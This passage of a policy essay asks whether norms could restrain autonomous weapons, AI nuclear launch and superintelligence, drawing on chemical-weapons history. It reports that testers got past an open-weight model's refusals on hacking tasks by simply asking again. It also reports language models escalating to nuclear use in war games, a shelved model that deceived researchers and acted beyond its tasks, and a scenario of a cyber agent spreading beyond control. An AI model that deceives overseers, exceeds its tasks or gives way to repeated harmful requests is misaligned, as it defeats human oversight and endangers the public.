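Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that the references to human control did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. A government can therefore accept the wording while rejecting campaigners' interpretation of it.

In November the Convention's members met to decide what to do next, and most supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions, and by half past three governments had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, with its legal status undecided. ABC News'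 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the work is due to finish in 2028. Supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as happened with land mines.

The United States has also become less willing to accept such limits. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Tan adds that the Trump administration is revising a 2023 Pentagon directive that contains safeguards like those deleted in Geneva.

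The United States and Russia both say that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, as bdnews24 (2026) reports. Neither claims that machines may kill unlawfully. By Hurd's test, their position acknowledges the standing of the laws of war, but it is not evidence for a special norm for autonomous weapons. Two of the states whose consent matters most don't think they need to excuse letting machines choose targets.

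A rule against using autonomous weapons on people might be easier to defend than a required degree of control. The December 2025 draft said that states should restrict the weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would exclude people. Such a rule would allow a machine to attack a tank but not soldiers on foot. Soldiers inside tanks could still be killed, but officers would know what they were forbidden to do. The rule would also be a simple, absolute ban, like the one on lasers designed to blind, and Lamberth and Scharre found that such bans last best in wartime.

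Even then, an outsider might not be able to tell who had broken the rule. Inspectors can find sarin in a soil sample years after an attack. But a drone strike leaves the same crater whether a person or a program picked the target, and the evidence of which one did is in records the attacker keeps.

### Who decides to launch

Keeping nuclear weapons under human control is the narrowest of these proposals and the one on which rivals have come closest to agreeing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance in an otherwise modest dialogue. When that paper appeared in April 2025, the Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks.

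After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent reported an agreement on involving humans in military decisions. It covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who glances at a screen before approving a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision. The description of the November agreement also comes from Bessent, whereas in 2024 the two governments described their understanding themselves and specified nuclear weapons.

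Leaders should find it fairly easy to accept human control of nuclear launch, because few want to give away their most important power. Automation still has some appeal, though. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, since the enemy can't hope that a leader will lose his nerve.

A violation would be almost impossible to see. From the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, designed to allow retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Officers in a bunker apparently still had to take the final step. Most outsiders learned of the system only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

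AI could also weaken the nuclear taboo while a person remains in charge. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three leading language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced the move it intended to make and chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with no numbers to show which were more extreme.

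Payne found that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment" to escalation. The models treated nuclear weapons as another means of coercion, although they rarely chose an all-out attack. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. Deadlines also mattered a great deal. One model seemed passive when a game had no time limit but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it would otherwise lose at the deadline.

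These were games, and the models had no lives to lose. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. The program also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. Human players, too, use nuclear weapons in war games when they would never do so in life. Payne did not compare the models with human players, but he cites an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models released since then might behave differently.

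The result is still worrying because a taboo can keep advisers from suggesting an option at all. McNamara and Rusk refused ever to recommend first use, so a president would have had to raise the idea himself. An AI adviser that lists a nuclear strike among several sensible options raises it for him, and a tired official with ten minutes to decide may be inclined to trust the list. A norm of human control would therefore need to cover advice as well as the decision to launch. This makes the norm less simple, since armed forces already use software to detect attacks and plan responses.

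### What outsiders can see

Work on superintelligence should be easier to detect than autonomous weapons or automated launch, because building it with current methods would probably take a great deal of equipment, and other governments could see much of it.

| Part of AI development | What an outsider can see | What an inspector could add |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of advanced chips | A few factories and suppliers | A count of the chips leaving them |
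| Large data centers | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | A count of the chips inside |
| Groups of about 1,000 chips | Very little | A search, if someone gives a tip |
| Whether chips are training a model or running one | Almost nothing | A partial answer, with access to the chips |
| What a finished model can do | Little before its release | Test results, which may miss some abilities |
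| Research on algorithms | Published papers | Interviews with researchers |
| Copies of a model's weights | Nothing | Very little, because the file is easy to copy and hide |

Scher and colleagues would verify compliance by monitoring chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants, and governments would track new ones from the factory. This is practical because few companies can make advanced chips, and the largest models need thousands of them. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a data center with 100,000 of them needs well over 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand need roughly one megawatt, which would be hard to notice among ordinary factories and offices.

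The draft would let people go on using existing models, so inspectors would have to find the chips and then tell whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers will develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, and would give inspectors physical access until then. The difference has become less clear, however, because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of practice tasks, and much of the computing in this training consists of running the model.

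Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could also leak sensitive information, and governments would worry about this most where AI serves their armed forces. Chemical companies had similar fears about their trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site negotiate what inspectors see and cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. An AI company could protect its trade secrets in the same way only if inspectors could check the chips without reading the software on them.

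Handing AI research over to AI would be harder still to detect. A laboratory that did so would have the same buildings, chips and staff as before, but AI would decide which experiments to run. Even the researchers might disagree about when that change had happened. Scher and colleagues propose to police forbidden research partly through interviews and whistleblowers, so this part of the agreement would depend on what employees were willing to reveal.

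They believe the whole system could have prevented superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, though they warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. They also think the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Whether a norm needs witnesses

Once actors have internalized a norm, their compliance depends little on whether others could see a violation. Most doctors keep their patients' secrets when nobody could catch them talking, and most people would not rob a sleeping stranger on an empty train. This is legitimacy in Hurd's sense.

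A taboo does need to be clear to the person who might break it. A doctor knows when she is revealing a secret, even if nobody else does. Officers would know whether they had set a weapon to hunt people, and military engineers would know whether a missile could launch without a human order. But a researcher who lets an AI system plan one more experiment than last month may not know whether she has handed the research over to it. For recursive self-improvement, a definition that researchers could apply to their own work might therefore strengthen a norm more than better satellites would.

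Visibility matters more while a norm is forming. People can't condemn violations they never hear about, and governments are more likely to join in restraint if they can see others doing so. Victims and journalists helped keep the chemical weapons taboo alive by showing the world what gas attacks had done. But the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program for years without disgrace because other governments couldn't prove it existed.

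Rivals who already partly trust each other may need only weak inspections. In the earlier game with a shared risk of disaster, a state that put the risk at 30 percent would hold back only if it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. Suppose it is 40 percent sure, and inspectors then visit the rival and find nothing. If inspectors catch a cheat 70 percent of the time and never accuse an honest state, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69 percent, so the state should hold back as well. Inspectors who caught just over a third of cheats would be enough to raise that chance above 50 percent.

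Deterrence required far more in the earlier example, where a project was worth trying unless rivals had at least a 95 percent chance of stopping it. The figures in both examples are invented, but the difference between reassurance and deterrence is real. Inspections that miss too many violations to stop a determined cheat could still reassure governments that already prefer mutual restraint.

Employees can report some of what satellites miss. An engineer may report a secret training run if they think it is wrong, but probably won't if they think the rule against it is pointless bureaucracy. To rely on whistleblowers, governments would have to protect them from prosecution and from losing their careers, which is difficult when the project is a state secret.

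## Whether a prohibition can survive the spread of know-how

Inspectors and whistleblowers can do the most while only a few organizations can train the most advanced AI. That number will probably grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and weaker developers learn from stronger ones. Most governments that could make poison gas don't, although knowledge of how to make it spread long ago. This is evidence against the view, held by many skeptics, that any prohibition would fail as the knowledge spread.

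### How AI capability spreads

Part of the spread comes from better algorithms. Researchers design more efficient software, choose training data more carefully, and teach models to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Other laboratories can adopt these methods once researchers publish them or move to a new employer.

Copying a finished model is much faster. Anyone can download an open-weight model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. Safeguards inside the model do little to replace this control. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the study's hacking tasks, the testers got past the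 refusals by asking again a few times.

Developers can also learn from a model whose weights they don't have. In distillation, they ask a stronger model huge numbers of questions, collect the answers and train their own model to imitate them. This gives them some of the benefit of the stronger developer's research without repeating it. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, says OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

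Copying and distillation both require a stronger model that already exists. If nobody had trained a superintelligent system, nobody could download one or train another model on its answers. Better algorithms, however, could bring the first such system within reach of more developers even if everyone had obeyed a ban until then.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. By this measure, the best open-weight models in the first months of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The lag is longer for hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks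 but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train toward questions they have seen.

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged the same model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI does not predict how soon open models will match them.

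Follower models are often much cheaper to use. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later and cost $0.28. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which were released four months apart. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Prices depend partly on how much profit a company wants, so these figures are a rough guide to how quickly underlying costs are falling.

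Chips have spread much less than know-how. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips may have made up a third of China's total by the end of 2025, though that estimate is very uncertain. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

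In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best American ones, Parekh reports. The United States had seven times as much computing power but led by less than a year, partly because Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries and distilled American models. In November the United States began requiring licenses for data centers in five countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation stopped completely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) includes the same figure. If the researchers are right, even a successful crackdown would delay Chinese developers by only a few more months.

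### A fixed limit that measures less each year

Better algorithms also weaken any rule that defines dangerous AI by how much computing power was used to train it. Four models in Epoch AI's data show this.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
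| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which used a fifth as much computing and scored 20 points higher. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was only about 8 points. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 half a year later with about one-86th of the computing, although Epoch AI describes its computing figure for Grok 4 as speculative. Some of the savings may also be smaller than they appear, because a developer's total leaves out the computing that went into any stronger model it distilled.

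A lower threshold would last longer, but not indefinitely. Judging by a comparison of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the computing needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by a factor of at least 1.8 a year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the requirement fell 1.8-fold each year, a developer could train the system within the limit after a little under eight years. If it fell threefold each year, the wait would be about four years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then forbid more and more harmless models, and engineers would find it hard to feel strongly about a number that kept changing.

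### Knowing how and refusing

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a ban on AI agents that could plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own would fail, because code spreads in a way that material for nuclear bombs does not. For example, after a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals quickly took them up. Dubber and Lazar add that such weapons would be cheap, that attackers could easily deny using them, and that inspections would be difficult because a government that reveals a software flaw can no longer exploit it. They conclude that a ban would do least to restrain outlaw states and criminals, who are the most willing to take risks, and might make defenders complacent. They would rather slow the spread of these weapons and strengthen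 defenses.

This is a good argument against relying on denial, but chemical weapons show that a prohibition can survive when denial fails. German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and industrial countries have made chlorine for much longer. Yet only eight of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members have ever declared a stockpile, although many more could have built one.

Some of the others had little reason to want these weapons, because gas is of limited use to most armies and some governments rely on an ally's protection. A few others may have hidden their weapons. The figure therefore overstates the strength of the norm. Still, the prohibition survived the spread of the knowledge, and it became stricter long after the knowledge was common.

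A taboo that people have internalized matters most where denying access has failed. If only one factory could make poison gas, guarding it would be enough. But nearly any adult could poison a neighbor with household chemicals, and societies depend mainly on people not wanting to. As know-how spreads, AI becomes more like household chemicals and less like plutonium, so restraint would have to rely more on what people believe.

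Unlike knowledge of how to make poison gas, AI know-how becomes more valuable as it improves. A government that learned to make sarin in 1960 gained little by learning to make it better in 1990. With AI, the temptation to break a norm would grow along with the number of people able to break it.

### How many violations a norm can take

On March 20, 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush. The attack killed more than a dozen people, and thousands sought treatment. The sect had recruited chemists, built its own factory and used sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before. Its members did not care about the norm against chemical weapons that governments had developed among themselves.

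The norm survived anyway. No government took the attack as permission to use gas. Japan outlawed sarin production within weeks and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. The norm later survived Syria's attacks too. Each violation was terrible for its victims, but its physical effects were limited, and everyone else had time to condemn it.

A ban on superintelligence might not survive its first violation, because a single uncontrollable system could do irreversible harm. The spread of know-how makes a violation more likely, because more actors have to hold back. The table below gives the chance that nobody breaks a prohibition in ten years, if each actor has the same independent chance of breaking it each year.

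| Yearly chance that an actor breaks it | 5 capable actors | 50 capable actors | 500 capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

If 50 actors were capable of violating the prohibition and each had a 1 in 100 chance of doing so each year, there would be about five violations in a decade. The norm against gas could probably survive that, but a norm that can't survive one violation would almost certainly fail. Real actors influence one another, however. A strong norm would make all of them more reliable at once, while news of a secret project might tempt several others to start their own.

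A ban could tolerate more violations if it forbade an earlier step, such as starting a large training run without permission, because other governments could then discover the project and stop it before it produced anything dangerous. This works only if there is enough time between the forbidden step and the danger. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and recursive self-improvement might shorten it to weeks.

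Alternatively, the first superintelligent system might be controllable and give its owner no lasting advantage. The ban could then survive a violation, but there would have been less need for it. The more dangerous superintelligence is, the stronger the reason to ban it and the fewer violations the ban can survive.

Other kinds of AI restraint can tolerate more violations. Dubber and Lazar point out that a physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so losing control of one would be more like an industrial accident than a global catastrophe. A norm against letting machines choose human targets could therefore survive many violations, as the norm against gas has. The greater danger is that unpunished violations would gradually become routine, as may be happening with tear gas.

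The spread of AI hardly matters for nuclear launch, because only nine governments have nuclear weapons. One of them could let a machine make launch decisions, then return them to humans years later without incident. The norm against delegating these decisions could survive that, though a single mistaken launch might kill millions.

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model can't be undone, but the damage is limited to what that model can do and comes after a delay, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare. The delay may not be long enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A norm against publishing such models could survive one release, but people would still have to deal with the consequences of every release.

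Autonomous cyber agents may be the worst case apart from superintelligence, because many groups could build them and a single escape might be irreversible. In Dubber and Lazar's scenario, an agent copies itself across networks worldwide, and defenders can never be sure they have found every copy. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a model in pieces on many distant computers would be slow and unreliable, but they think a well-funded government could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

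### Slow norms and fast technology

In *Shaping new norms for AI* (2024), Andrea Baronchelli, a physicist who studies how conventions form, argues that AI changes much faster than norms do, and calls this an unprecedented challenge. The weapons norms formed slowly. More than ninety years passed between the pledge against gas shells and a full ban on chemical weapons, and it took almost twenty years after Hiroshima for senior US officials to come close to internalizing the nuclear taboo. By contrast, Epoch AI's score for the best models rose from 126 to about 159 in the three years after GPT-4's release. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best models, anyone could download a model with a new ability long before people had settled on a norm about using it.

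Hurrying has its own dangers. Baronchelli's example is Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. It stayed in force for 31 years. A taboo based on a mistaken picture of AI could be even harder to remove, since no parliament can repeal it.

But norms can also form quickly. Baronchelli describes models and laboratory experiments in which conventions compete, perhaps for a long time, until one suddenly wins. In an experiment he helped to run, a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn an established convention. However, the participants were agreeing on names for things, and a player loses nothing by switching to a new name once the others have. A company that gave up superintelligence could lose a great deal, so a committed quarter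 of the industry might not persuade anyone else.

Scientific publishing is a more realistic example. Within about two months of ChatGPT's release, several leading publishers and journals ruled that it could not be listed as an author. They could act so quickly because they already required authors to be accountable for their work, and a program can't be. Price calls this grafting. The rule also barely inconvenienced researchers, since they could still use ChatGPT. Rules requiring them to disclose that use have been harder to enforce.

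AI may change how quickly norms form. Baronchelli expects programs posing as people on social media to join arguments about what is acceptable. These programs could make up part of the minority needed to start a cascade. If users learned to distrust what they saw others doing, an even smaller minority could overturn a norm, as happens in some models. A taboo on some kind of AI might then form faster than the weapons taboos did, and it might also collapse faster.

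Rapid technical progress causes the most trouble for norms that depend on what the technology can currently do. Several schools and universities banned ChatGPT soon after it appeared, and Baronchelli doubted that such bans could be a lasting solution. A rule that only a person may decide to launch nuclear weapons doesn't need revising when software improves, but a norm against handing AI research to AI is much more vulnerable to such progress, because researchers delegate a little more each year and may get used to each step before anyone objects.

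A norm against superintelligence could form before the technology exists, as the norm against gas shells did, but it might not have decades to recover from an early failure.

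## Whether commercial interests block internalization

Companies that expect to profit from a technology have a reason to oppose a norm against it, and they often have the money to do so. The American chemical industry helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol in 1926, but seventy years later the industry lobbied for a much stricter treaty. AI companies have far more at stake than chemical makers did on either occasion.

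### The campaign against the Geneva Protocol

In 1922 the US Senate approved a ban on gas warfare by 72 votes to none. The ban was part of a naval treaty that never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines. The Geneva Protocol repeated the language on gas, so President Calvin Coolidge had reason to expect another easy vote. The Senate had approved the naval treaty within seven weeks of its signing, but it didn't debate the Protocol until December 1926, a year and a half after American delegates had signed it, and opponents used that time to organize.

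General Amos Fries, the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, led the opponents of ratifying the Geneva Protocol. The online history *U.S. Ratification Failure* lists his allies as the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. Meselson, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, describes a large lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, whose only purpose was to prevent ratification. Supporters of the Protocol had no comparable organization.

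Opponents of the Protocol argued that gas was humane because it disabled many soldiers but killed few. According to British army figures, which historians now dispute, only 3 percent of gas casualties died. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", and its opinion carried weight because many veterans had lived through gas attacks. The American Chemical Society told senators that countries always use an effective weapon if they have one. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, wrote in favor of the ban, but the senators who supported it mostly just corrected misunderstandings. The Protocol went back to committee without a vote.

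Profit explains only part of this campaign. The Chemical Warfare Service had an annual budget of about $1.2 million in the late 1920s, too little to matter much to a large industry. The Service was also fighting for its own survival. The war had brought chemists new prestige, and at least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had worked for the Service during it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to help people internalize norms, but here a profession defended a weapon that many of its members were proud of.

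The rest of the delay had more to do with Vietnam. President Truman withdrew the Protocol from the Senate in the late 1940s, along with other old treaties. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* explains that when President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, he insisted that it did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate's foreign relations committee would not accept this interpretation. In 1974 the Ford administration kept it but promised not to use either substance first in war, with a few exceptions, such as rescue missions. The Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States ratified it in 1975.

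An industry can keep a country out of a treaty without stopping the norm behind it from influencing policy. The lobby kept the United States out of the treaty, but in 1943 President Roosevelt still said that civilized opinion had outlawed gas and promised that the United States would not use it first.

### Why chemical makers changed sides

Accounts differ on whether the chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because thousands of businesses make or use chemicals. The largest manufacturers clearly supported it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing that April, includes a letter of support from the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, signed by executives of Dow, DuPont and about 40 other companies.

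Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, objected that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Senator Joe Biden replied that about 2,000 companies would have obligations, and 90 percent of those would only have to fill in a short form. Both sides had a point, because the association's members were few but owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical production capacity. Some companies may have been divided internally. A critic of the treaty submitted a letter from the head of Sterling Chemicals, although another Sterling executive had just signed the association's letter.

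Helms and his allies said that small firms would suffer most. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes an officer of the main small-business lobby, who denied that his organization opposed the treaty and said he no longer expected it to affect his members. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an industry association executive who said that senators always acted surprised when he came to argue for the treaty.

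The association had favored a ban since 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives three reasons. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred to help write the treaty rather than have governments impose one. They also expected good publicity if they supported a ban and very bad publicity if they opposed it. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had convinced them that military work could ruin their reputations.

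By 1997 they also had sales to protect. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Frederick Webber, the association's president, warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the United States stayed out, and President Bill Clinton gave the same warning in remarks printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). A review of Jonathan Tucker's book *War of Nerves* in The New York Review of Books gives the industry's motives as public relations and the threat of losing European trade. But the association first supported a ban about fifteen years before the treaty existed, so lost trade can't explain that early support.

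The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty, suggested in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called charges like this shameful and pointed to the industry's long support for strict export controls. But the Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to loosen some of those controls eventually, and thought this gave companies a strong incentive to support it.

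Companies also shaped the inspections. In 1991 they asked negotiators to extend random inspections to many more kinds of chemical plants. This would make cheating harder. It would also spread the burden to foreign competitors, since the original plan would have fallen mostly on Western factories. The negotiators adopted part of the proposal.

Webber told the senators that the treaty was "the right thing to do", and he may well have believed it. But his members were giving up a product they had already stopped making, so their support is weak evidence of how they would have behaved with something to lose. Better evidence comes from 1990, when Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas and the government gave up trying to force the sale. But the sale was small, and Occidental's parent company was still dealing with a scandal over toxic waste at Love Canal, in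 New York State.

Nuclear weapons never had a mass market. In the United States, the government was the only customer, and it paid contractors whether or not it ever used the bombs they built. Arms companies had reason to want larger arsenals, but a taboo on use cost them nothing. Norms against some uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, would also cost companies very little, but a norm against building superintelligence would stop them from developing a product that some of them hope to sell.

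### How much money depends on progress in AI

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by October 2026, including over $1 trillion by Alphabet and over $800 billion by Meta. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some purchases unrelated to data centers, so it is not a yearly budget. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts expected spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion.

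A company that has signed a 30-year lease on a building has to keep paying even if governments forbid it to train larger models there. It could use the chips in it to run existing models instead. How much it would lose therefore depends on whether it is counting on revenue from existing models or from much more capable ones to cover the lease.

Shareholders' expectations matter too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It sold about $81 billion of shares and closed that day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion. If investors attributed even a tenth of that value to systems that a ban would forbid, the ban would cost them about $175 billion. Chemical companies had far less to lose when they endorsed a ban in 1978.

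AI companies also pay many of their employees partly in shares, so a researcher who argues for stopping a project may be putting her own savings and her colleagues' at risk. This makes it harder for a norm of restraint to take hold the way medical ethics does, through colleagues' disapproval of violations. A public listing has a mixed effect, because employees who can sell their shares can also afford to resign. Governments add to the pressure when they treat a leading AI industry as a source of national pride.

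Shareholders are also willing to take more risk than society should accept, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and a risky new model would add 100 if all went well. If it went badly, the company would be worth nothing and other people would suffer damage of 50,000. The owners gain on average if the chance of disaster is below about 9 percent (100 ÷ 1,100). When everyone's losses are counted, the chance has to be below about 0.2 percent (100 ÷ 51,100). If customers also gained 100 from the model, that limit would rise only to about 0.4 percent.

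If the risk of disaster were anywhere between 0.4 and 9 percent, the company could calculate honestly and carefully and still release a model that is bad for the world. The threat of lawsuits would not change this, since a bankrupt company can't pay damages. Owners who thought the disaster might kill them too would be more cautious, but only if they believed the warnings.

### Lobbying and elections

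AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on politics. Most of the money went through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

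The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

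The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and attributes their caution to public anger over data centers and jobs. In November, most of the Republicans they had backed in the closest races lost, and voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

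The public seems harder to ignore than it was in 1926, when most Americans disapproved of poison gas but few pressured the Senate. Supporters of regulation also have money this time. But much of it comes from an AI developer, and the stronger safeguards that Public First wants fall far short of a prohibition.

Companies can also influence laws more quietly. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

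Anthropic had the same reason to draft a bill as the chemical association had to join the treaty talks, since a company that expects regulation would rather help write it. This does not make either of them insincere. But the chemical makers asked for broader inspections than governments would adopt, while safety advocates thought Anthropic asked for too little.

### Restraint inside AI companies

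AI companies do sometimes hold back. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal, which had revealed the decision, reported that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its tasks (summarized in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help.

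OpenAI's decision meant giving up a better product in the middle of a race. But few customers would want an assistant that deceives them, and a public failure could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so self-interest is enough to explain the decision. OpenAI had also built the model already, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

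The limits on cryptography research are slightly better evidence of a norm. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in encryption methods and reported them to the US government. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Computer security researchers customarily keep a flaw quiet until someone can fix it, so the companies already had an accepted norm to follow. Because both companies held back, neither lost ground to the other.

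Even so, they were acting under pressure. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, the US government's code-breaking agency, wanted both companies to pause this research. The companies restricted what they shared but did not announce a pause in their statement. A limit on what a company shares is much easier for it to accept than a limit on what it may discover.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before going further. OpenAI said in November 2026 that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But in its April 2025 framework revision, it had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that any adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe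 harm, and to announce the change publicly.

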